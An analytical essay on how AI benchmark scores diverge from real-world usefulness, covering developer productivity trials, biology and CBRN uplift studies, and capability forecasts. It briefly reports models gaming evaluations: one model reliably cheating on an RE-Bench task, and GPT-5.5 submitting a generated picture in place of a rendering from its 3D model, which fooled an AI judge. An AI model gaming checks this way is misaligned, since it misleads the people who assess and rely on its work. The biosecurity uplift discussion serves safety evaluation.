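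Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts, all of which count against AI in the break-even rule. They were also idle slightly more. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.

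Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge the AI lacked. The trial was too small to separate their effects. But the slowdown was greater on tasks developers knew well, so the same tools could have helped a newcomer to the same project. Developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, which counts against the idea that they only needed a little more practice.

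The slowdown is a result about early 2025 tools, and developers now have much better ones.

### What happens when developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The estimated time savings were 18% for those ten and 4% for the other 47, though neither estimate was statistically significant.

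A bigger problem is that 30% to 50% of the developers withheld some tasks, which biases the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts six ordinary tasks to 57 minutes each and the other four, which suit it well, to 30 minutes each.

| Tasks | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary tasks | 360 | 342 | 5% |
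| Four tasks that suit AI | 240 | 120 | 50% |
| All ten | 600 | 462 | 23% |

The developer knows that any task submitted to the trial may have to be done without AI, so they hold back the four that suit AI. METR randomizes the other six and correctly finds a time saving of 5% on those. But AI would save this developer 23% across all ten tasks, and randomization can't correct for the four that never entered the trial.

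Developers who expect the most from AI also tend not to sign up for the study, because they are the least willing to do half their work without it. One who did take part said working by hand was like "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber.

Developers can also drop tasks after random assignment. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers drop the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI falls and AI looks less useful than it is. Task times were also hard to measure because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran. Counting all of that time toward the agent's task would make AI look slower.

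The bias is downward only if developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and the first trial gives reason to doubt that they can. TFD (2026) checked this with METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI saved about 12% of the time on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others, so their expectations seem to be somewhat informative. The evidence is weak, though. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimenting, partly because it produced a larger difference, and doesn't report the uncertainty.

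TFD also made a rough adjustment for the missing work, deliberately choosing assumptions that favoured a large effect. Assuming that half of all tasks and developers were missing raised the overall saving from 6% to about 20%, which TFD doesn't offer as a best guess. For 20% to be right, the missing half would have to save about 34% on average, since (6 + 34) / 2 = 20. The highest saving TFD estimated for any developer in the trial was 25%. An average of 34% is still conceivable, since one developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

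### Newer ways to measure the gain

If developers won't work without AI, researchers can ask them what they think it adds. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked the question.

The difference makes sense if people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done, which METR calls task substitution. Its *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value. For example, a researcher who used to spend 40 hours a week on analysis might finish it in 30 with AI and spend the other 10 building charts. Those charts would have taken 100 hours by hand but are worth only as much as 4 hours of analysis.

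| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old tasks | 40 / 30 | 1.3 times |
| Speed on everything now done | (40 + 100) / 40 | 3.5 times |
| Value of the week's work | (40 + 4) / 40 | 1.1 times |

All three figures are correct, but an employer who read the second as a gain in output would be badly misled.

The gains reported in the survey may be too high. The median respondent, looking back, thought AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial was under way that month and found a slowdown, although it involved different people and measured time rather than value. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. Two of them had public work METR could examine, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about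 the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also lean toward people with strong views.

METR's latest experiment avoids the refusal problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

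The pilot has only one task, so participants can't hold back the tasks that suit AI. But it compares two models and has no group without AI. People working without AI might do much worse than either group or, in principle, better. Success is also unusually easy to measure, because a computer can time the script. Much of what the maintainers objected to, such as code that ignored a project's conventions, wouldn't affect that measure.

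### More code without more finished software

Even if AI helps each developer write more code, customers may not benefit, because somebody still has to review the extra code. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of code changes, assigned tasks and meetings from January 2021 to March 2026 to study 718 companies. Companies adopted AI tools at different times, so they compared the change in each company's output after adoption with the change over the same period at companies that had not yet adopted them, or never did.

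| After companies adopted AI agents | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +30% |
| Saved changes to code | +20% |
| Changes submitted for review | +23% |
| Tasks and whole projects completed | Small increase, not statistically significant |

The data rule out an increase in completed work of more than 12%, well below the increase in code. A simple count of tasks would miss a shift to bigger ones, but Chen and Stratton found no sign that tasks had grown. They found that reviews took longer and involved more comments, and that reviewers sent back a larger share of changes, as one would expect if AI-written code often resembles the changes METR's maintainers turned down.

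Companies weren't randomly assigned an adoption date, so the comparison assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths. That assumption might fail if, say, a company adopted agents just as it started a difficult project. Still, the study covers a large amount of ordinary work, and its main result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the tools.

Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports that DORA, a research programme on how teams release software, linked AI adoption to higher throughput (teams deliver more changes) and greater instability (more of those changes cause problems). This is only an association, but on a team where both occur, developers could honestly praise the tool while the people who handle its failures complain about it.

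### Whether better models are closing the gap

Early coding agents disappointed some users despite strong test results. Chowdhury and Kumar cite Cognition's agent Devin, which did impressively on SWE-bench but performed unevenly in hands-on trials. It failed unexpectedly with some software tools and got stuck in slow, error-prone loops on complex problems. Chowdhury and Kumar give no success rates, so the example can't serve as a baseline for measuring progress.

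The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects, including computer-aided design and architecture as well as software. Human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the work as at least equal to a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the top success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months, with Claude Fable 5 as the new leader. This is rapid progress by a standard close to expert review, though agents still fail on most projects. Because the agents work alone, the index doesn't measure whether an architect or a mechanical designer would save time by using one.

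The center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match their verdicts on older models.

| Models tested | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overrated the newer ones. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of rendering one from its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A judge that doesn't open the 3D file can't catch this. If newer models get better at producing things that look finished, the gap between automatic scores and expert acceptance can widen even while the work improves.

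METR's maintainer study provides weak evidence of the same pattern. Scores from the automatic grader rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field on release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, maintainers' acceptance rate rose faster than the grader's scores. The data are consistent with a gap that is growing, steady or slowly closing, and they include no models released after 2025.

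The evidence that better models save more time is stronger. The pilot with Fable 5 found a large advantage for the newer model, though on only one task. It also had no missing tasks, which make METR's two developer trials hard to compare.

A model can save more time and still fall short of a professional standard. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its index of benchmark results. An employer could reasonably refuse to accept such work as finished and still want its staff to use the models.

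## What the gap means for studies of AI uplift

A biology test is most useful for safety when a model does badly on it, because a model that knows less than a virologist probably can't replace one. Developers could therefore use low scores to help rule out the risk that a model would help someone make a biological weapon. As METR explains, this stopped working in 2025, when models began to outscore specialists. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

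A high benchmark score doesn't prove that a beginner with the model could do a virologist's work, and the trials in courts, clinics and software are good reasons not to assume it. To find out, developers had to measure what people could do with the model, and few had tried. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with such a trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan.

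### Beginners in a real laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public trial of this kind in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on tasks that resemble stages in making a virus. They had equipment and safety training but no instructions, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

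Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the group without AI (6.6%) completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task.

| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
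| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who never starts a task fails every step in it, so a single early advantage is counted many times.

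Participants with AI came to doubt that it was helping. The difficulty of the work doesn't easily explain this, since both groups reported similar effort and frustration. The doubters had good reason to complain about wrong answers, but they couldn't see how they would have done without the models. Their opinion of the AI fell even though their group was, if anything, slightly ahead on most of the work.

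### Why nine finishers settle so little

If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8% against 6.6%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is correspondingly wide. The data are compatible with AI either more than doubling the chance of finishing or cutting it by three-quarters.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates than they found, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they found, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

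Small gains at each stage can also add up to a meaningful effect that a trial this size can't detect. Suppose AI makes a beginner 1.2 times as likely to succeed at each of three stages. The chance of finishing all three then rises by a factor of 1.2³, or about 1.7, from 6.6% to 11.4%. A trial would need roughly 550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, about seven times as many as Active Site had.

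Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimates that AI makes a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true effect has a 95% chance of lying in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The estimated chance of some benefit is 85.5%. So a very large effect is unlikely for these users and these AI models, and a modest benefit is more likely than none. However, the researchers turned to this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned from the start.

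Readers also disagree about what held the participants back. Laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people get from practice and struggle to put into words, and some took the result as proof that a chatbot can't supply it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) checked this against the participants' notebooks and conversations.

In the DNA task, participants had to choose materials on a computer before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, so poor manual skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. A recount found that only 29 people began the manual work with a choice and a method that could have succeeded. Their success rate was 41%, compared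 with 21% in the original analysis.

The AI models had often given these people bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect even if participants' manual skills were no better. However, the 41% may overstate what the rest of the group could do, because the people who chose correctly could also have been the most capable.

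### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Share expected to finish all core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
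|---|---|---|
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (77) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All of these medians were too high for the AI group. The virologists' was the furthest off, but much of their error was about people without AI. They expected 30% of beginners to finish using only the internet, more than four times the real share. Their two medians imply that AI would raise success by a third, which is close to the pooled estimate, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling.

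With 17 virologists, some of this may be chance, but specialists may plausibly forget how hard their routine work is for a beginner. If a developer asks them what an amateur could do with a model, their answer will depend heavily on how hard they guess that work would be for the amateur.

After the forecasters saw the results, their median probability of a very damaging human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 who answered again didn't change their estimate. Such a small change seems about right, because the trial rules out little besides a very large effect.

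### Trials on a computer

AI made a much larger difference in a study done entirely on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI, an increase of about 3.5 times. The paper describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

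Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had an expert score, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Six of the eight benchmarks relied on a group of just ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, so the study's results are less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

The models alone often outscored the novices who used them, as in the Oxford trial of laypeople. This helps explain why the result differs so much from Active Site's. A novice can get the mark on a written test by copying a good answer, but in a laboratory they have to carry out the procedure and notice when something is going wrong.

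Trained biologists might do better with the same help. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. It included two trials with PhD-level biologists. In one, the biologists had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult piece of virology. Graders checked the plans for 18 critical errors, any of which would make a plan fail.

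The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete plan, and all but two people using Mythos Preview made at least four critical errors. On a virology benchmark, the same model scored 0.574, against an average of 0.221 for experts. **A model can score more than twice as high as specialists on a test and still leave a trained biologist with a plan that would fail for four separate reasons.**

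These groups are small, so their results are noisy. In an earlier trial, for example, biologists using Opus 4.5, an even older model, averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those using Opus 4.6. This may be partly because they had four days to do their 16 hours of work, one more than the later groups.

In Anthropic's other trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. The graders judged no plan to be both heavily improved by the model and likely to work. Anthropic reports no comparison group without AI for this trial, so the results can't show how much the model helped.

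Amazon has since tested non-experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that plans written with the model sometimes earned expert-level ratings for the quality of their instructions. Yet the researchers confirmed a material gain over public tools only for radiological attacks. A model can give expert-level instructions and still add little if the same person would have found equally good ones with a search engine.

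### Whether an expert's rejection carries over

If virologists try a model and decide it isn't worth their time, this gives its developer little evidence that the model is safe. The same tool can slow down an expert but save time for a less practised worker, as in the break-even example. Someone who can't do the task at all has no faster alternative, so a tool that usually fails may still be their best option.

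An expert's reasons for refusing a tool differ in how far they apply to someone who wants to do harm.

| Why an expert rejects the tool | Does it apply to a malicious beginner? |
|---|---|
| Working alone is faster | No, if the beginner can't do the work alone |
| The expert is liable for mistakes | Hardly, since the beginner already intends a crime |
| The tool fails too often | Only if failures are expensive or hard to notice |
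| The work is usable but below professional standards | No |
| The answers are wrong | Yes, and the beginner is less likely to notice |

In METR's study, software maintainers rejected some AI-written code because it was long-winded or ignored a project's conventions. Those rejections wouldn't reassure anyone worried about an attacker, who needs only code that runs. Rejections of code that didn't fix the problem are more reassuring, because such code wouldn't work for an attacker either.

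Repeated attempts weaken the reassurance further. Few professionals would put up with a tool that gives a usable result only 10% of the time. But a person who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one usable result (1 − 0.9²⁰), if the attempts are independent and the person can recognise a success.

Both conditions often fail. A model that has a fact wrong may repeat the mistake 20 times, and *Humanity's First Exam* found that models' errors cluster in particular kinds of question. Active Site's participants could make as many attempts as eight weeks allowed, and about 94% of them still didn't finish. So persistence is a serious concern where an attempt takes little time or effort and success is obvious, as when a program either runs or doesn't. It is less of a concern in a laboratory, where a failed attempt may take days and reveal little about why it failed.

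Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helps most where the user knows least, though one of them cautioned that people may just be worse at spotting errors outside their own field. Anthropic interprets its trials as showing that the model multiplies abilities people already have. These explanations are compatible, because a beginner could gain more than an expert and still be far from finishing the task, while a trained person might need help with only one remaining obstacle.

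This also limits what we can conclude from a null result among beginners. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the Active Site trial, notes that the trial directly tested only one threat, a novice attempting laboratory work. A team of trained biologists is a different threat and needs its own trial. Such trials are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

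A null result may also mean that people haven't learned to use the tool. Active Site's participants had four hours of AI training before they started. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to the models, and some participants hardly used the models. An attacker with months to spare might learn more, or might use software that someone else had built around the model.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. People who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells, and participants' faith in AI fell with practice. Neither finding is conclusive, since people who were struggling may have asked the most questions. Zhang and colleagues found that novices did better when they deferred more to the AI, which suggests that some of them were using it badly.

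### Designing trials that can answer the question

What a trial measures depends on its comparison group. Comparing AI users with people who have only the internet measures the total benefit of AI, while comparing them with people who have last year's model measures what a new release adds to what is already available. The second comparison may be more relevant to the decision a developer faces. The materials participants receive can also affect the result. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, every participant received the key published paper, and the AI group did no better than the others (0.53 against 0.58). Much of AI's benefit in that task may have been in helping people find the paper.

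In Amazon's trial, one group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. No group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement could be due to the AI or to another day's work. Giving the model to only a random half of the revising group on the second day would separate the two effects.

Uplift studies need a separate test of how practice with the model affects results. Researchers could give one AI group a short introduction and train another until its members could reliably get good answers on harmless problems. If the trained group did much better with the same model, a developer could learn little about determined users from a null result in the other group. Researchers could also run the model alone on the written parts of the task to see how much of its ability participants weren't using.

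Counting intermediate steps helps when few participants finish the task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task. Three of the five with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had no effect, an advantage at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

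Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before, so that each segment produces data from everyone. In Active Site's trial, participants couldn't attempt the virus task until they had succeeded at growing cells, so the people who reached it were no longer a random sample. Testing segments separately can't show whether anyone could do the whole job, so a trial still needs some people to attempt it from start to finish.

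People who refuse to work without AI are a harder problem. Active Site excluded anyone who wouldn't accept random assignment, as a randomized trial has to. If heavy AI users are the ones who refuse, the trial loses the people most likely to benefit, which was a problem in METR's second developer trial. Researchers can at least report how many people refused and how experienced they were with AI. They could also let the refusers do the tasks with AI, outside the random comparison, to see whether they do better than the trial's AI group.

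The control group must not use AI. Active Site blocked AI tools on its own devices, and only four of the 76 people in that group later admitted to occasional use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this kind of monitoring and keeping the same model versions throughout a study. Active Site instead added new models as companies released them, which is realistic but means the result can't be attributed to any particular model.

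Any single trial goes out of date, so METR proposes running one about every six months and relying on benchmarks in between. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, too little time for an eight-week study. The proposal therefore depends on tightening safeguards after release, which a developer can't do once people can download the model. Benchmarks may also become more realistic. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw experimental data.

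Staffing is a bigger obstacle to running trials than cost. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, while METR puts the cost of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, at $2.9 million. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing an additional model is fairly cheap once the participants are there. Including an old model in each trial would help to show whether a change in results came from better models or from people getting better at using them.

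A repeat of the trial may need more participants as well as newer models. After seeing the 2025 results, forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to finish if Active Site reran the trial with 2026 models. If they are right, another trial of 153 people would be nearly as inconclusive as the last.

Researchers and developers should also agree before a trial on which results would trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic set the threshold for its virology trial at an average of fewer than 1.8 critical errors, and the actual average was 4.3, far too many to meet it. METR says developers should build the safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because the work can take months.

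A developer that strengthens safeguards only after a statistically significant result will usually clear a dangerous model if the trial is small. A safer rule is to keep the safeguards in place unless the trial rules out an effect above a stated size. The upper end of Active Site's pooled interval is 2.62, so the models it tested would pass if the limit were a threefold increase in success on a typical task, but fail if it were a twofold increase.

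## What the gap means for capability forecasts and safety thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. These can take months to build, so the developer has to forecast when its models will reach the threshold. Most forecasts start from test results. If those results overstate what a model can do in real work, the forecast date will be too early. The size of the error depends on whether the gap between tests and real work is steady or growing.

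### From a test result to a forecast

Many forecasts use a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. METR times people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), models did well on tasks that take people less than 4 minutes but succeeded less than 10% of the time on those over about 4 hours.

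A simple version of the curve, for a task of length *L* and a model with a 50% horizon of *H*, is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + L/H)

A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% chance of completing a 2-hour task and a 90% chance of completing one that takes about 53 minutes. For someone who can tolerate only one failure in ten, the useful horizon is therefore about a ninth of the headline figure. The real difference may be larger. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a 50% horizon of months for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon more like hours or days.

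The best-known forecast built on these measurements is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. It estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extends the growth in time horizons. The other, "benchmarks and gaps", allows separately for each way in which tests are easier than the job.

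The second method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that a program can score. People typically score 0.66 after eight hours, and Lifland and Jurkovic treated a score of 1.5 as saturation. The curve they fitted to past top scores reached 1.5 in 2026. They used only five of the seven tasks, dropping one because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it.

They then listed what a model with that score might still be unable to do, and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, each item would take. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own estimates.

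| What the model still has to manage | Lifland (months) | Jurkovic (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without supplied tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| A company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
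| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of these medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecasters ran simulations that included the uncertainty in each estimate and let AI speed up research along the way, rather than simply adding up the medians. But the table shows where they disagreed. They had reasonable data on task length and on cost and speed, and much less on the other five items, for which Jurkovic allowed 10.6 months in total and FutureSearch 48.4. That difference of more than three years comes almost entirely from judgments about how test tasks differ from real work.

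The third row is closest to what METR measured when maintainers reviewed code that had passed its tests. Lifland and Jurkovic didn't have that study. They estimated the row from how much RE-Bench scores fall when a model can't make several attempts and keep the best one.

In April 2025, Lifland's median date using this method was 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. Lifland moved his median to 2030 a month later after criticism of the model. In December, the forecasters disclosed a bug in their code that had made the median about nine months too early.

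### What a gap does to the date

Suppose a model's measured horizon is *H₀* today and doubles every *d* months. Suppose also that people can rely on it only for tasks *g* times shorter than the tests suggest. It becomes useful for tasks of length *L* when the measured horizon reaches *gL*, which takes

t = d × log₂(gL / H₀) = d × log₂(L / H₀) + d × log₂(g)

The last term is the delay caused by the gap. If usable ability is a quarter of measured ability and the horizon doubles every four months, the delay is 4 × log₂(4), or eight months. The delay is the same whether the target is a day's work or a year's.

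As the gap grows, so does the delay between measured and usable ability. Suppose measured ability still doubles every four months but usable ability doubles only every six. The table shows how long each would take to go from one-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Assumption | Months to reach 160-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| No gap | 29 |
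| Steady fourfold gap | 37 |
| No gap today, but usable ability doubles every six months | 44 |
| Fourfold gap today, and usable ability doubles every six months | 56 |

In the third row, the gap reaches about 13-fold by the end. For tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours), that row's delay would be 22 months instead of 15.

Lifland made an allowance of this kind in his forecast. He thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, but ten years on tasks like METR's. At his assumed doubling time of 4.5 months, that 20-fold gap delays the date by about 19 months. Part of the gap accounts for a different problem, that METR's timings didn't come from the best engineers working under strong incentives. The delay would also be shorter if progress sped up, as Lifland thought it well might.

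Is the gap steady or growing? METR's maintainer study seems at first to support a growing one, because scores from the automatic grader rose faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate. But a steady fourfold gap in time horizon can produce the same pattern. Using the simple curve above, success on one-hour tasks would look like this:

| Measured horizon | Success on the test | Success in real work | Difference |
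|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 33% | 11% | 22 points |
| 2 hours | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
| 8 hours | 89% | 67% | 22 points |

The difference in percentage points widens and then narrows, even though usable ability stays at a quarter of measured ability. So METR's result doesn't establish that the gap is growing in the sense that matters for a forecast.

The Center for AI Safety's attempt to automate its grading of freelance projects is better evidence that the gap is growing. The AI judge matched human verdicts on older models but greatly overrated newer ones. However, the center had tuned the judge on those older models, so some loss of accuracy was likely anyway. A steady gap is the better working assumption for software, where good tests catch many failures. It is less safe for design or writing, where a model can improve the look of its work faster than the substance. Both conclusions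 are tentative because neither study measured a time horizon in real work.

Time horizons are becoming less useful for forecasting. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the tasks behind its first estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and that even an expanded set was nearly saturated by early 2026. When a model passes almost every task, its horizon has to be extrapolated beyond the longest ones. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The tasks are also mostly software tasks, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people often share the time-horizon chart as if it applied to office work in general.

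### Measuring the speed-up inside laboratories

AI companies can avoid some of these problems by measuring how much AI helps with their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

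Since 46% is close to half, the agents' 50% horizon on this work was probably about two to four hours. If the same models had a 24-hour horizon on a test suite (an invented figure), the gap would be about eightfold, which would delay a forecast by 12 months at a four-month doubling time. Any company with both kinds of data could do this calculation with real figures and publish the result.

OpenAI's figure comes from real work, which makes it more relevant than a benchmark score, but researchers chose which tasks to give the agents. If they kept back tasks they expected an agent to fail, 46% is too high for their work as a whole. Their choices can also hide progress, as in Li's email example. If the tasks were split evenly between serving code and monitoring, and serving code then rose to three-quarters, the average success rate would drop from 52% to 38.5% even if the agents stayed the same.

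Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. An agent that finishes a task at that price may be technically impressive but not worth using for most work.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Chen and Stratton found the same pattern at other companies, where AI agents increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished work.

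The company's leadership has since sounded less certain. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

Of the three, only Anthropic has had outsiders assess its speed-up in such depth. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details.

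| Basis for the estimate | Current pace, compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR also guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace and the 80% estimate is right, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

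Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

The main measure is also an index built from benchmarks, so it could overstate how much real-world ability is accelerating if the gap between the two is growing. Suppose real-world ability used to rise 9 points for every 10 on the index and now rises 7. An acceleration of 1.9 times on the index would then be about 1.5 times in real work (1.9 × 7/9). A constant gap wouldn't cause this problem, because both would rise at the same rate. METR calls the link to broader ability uncertain, and the increasing saturation of Anthropic's benchmarks makes the top of the scale less reliable.

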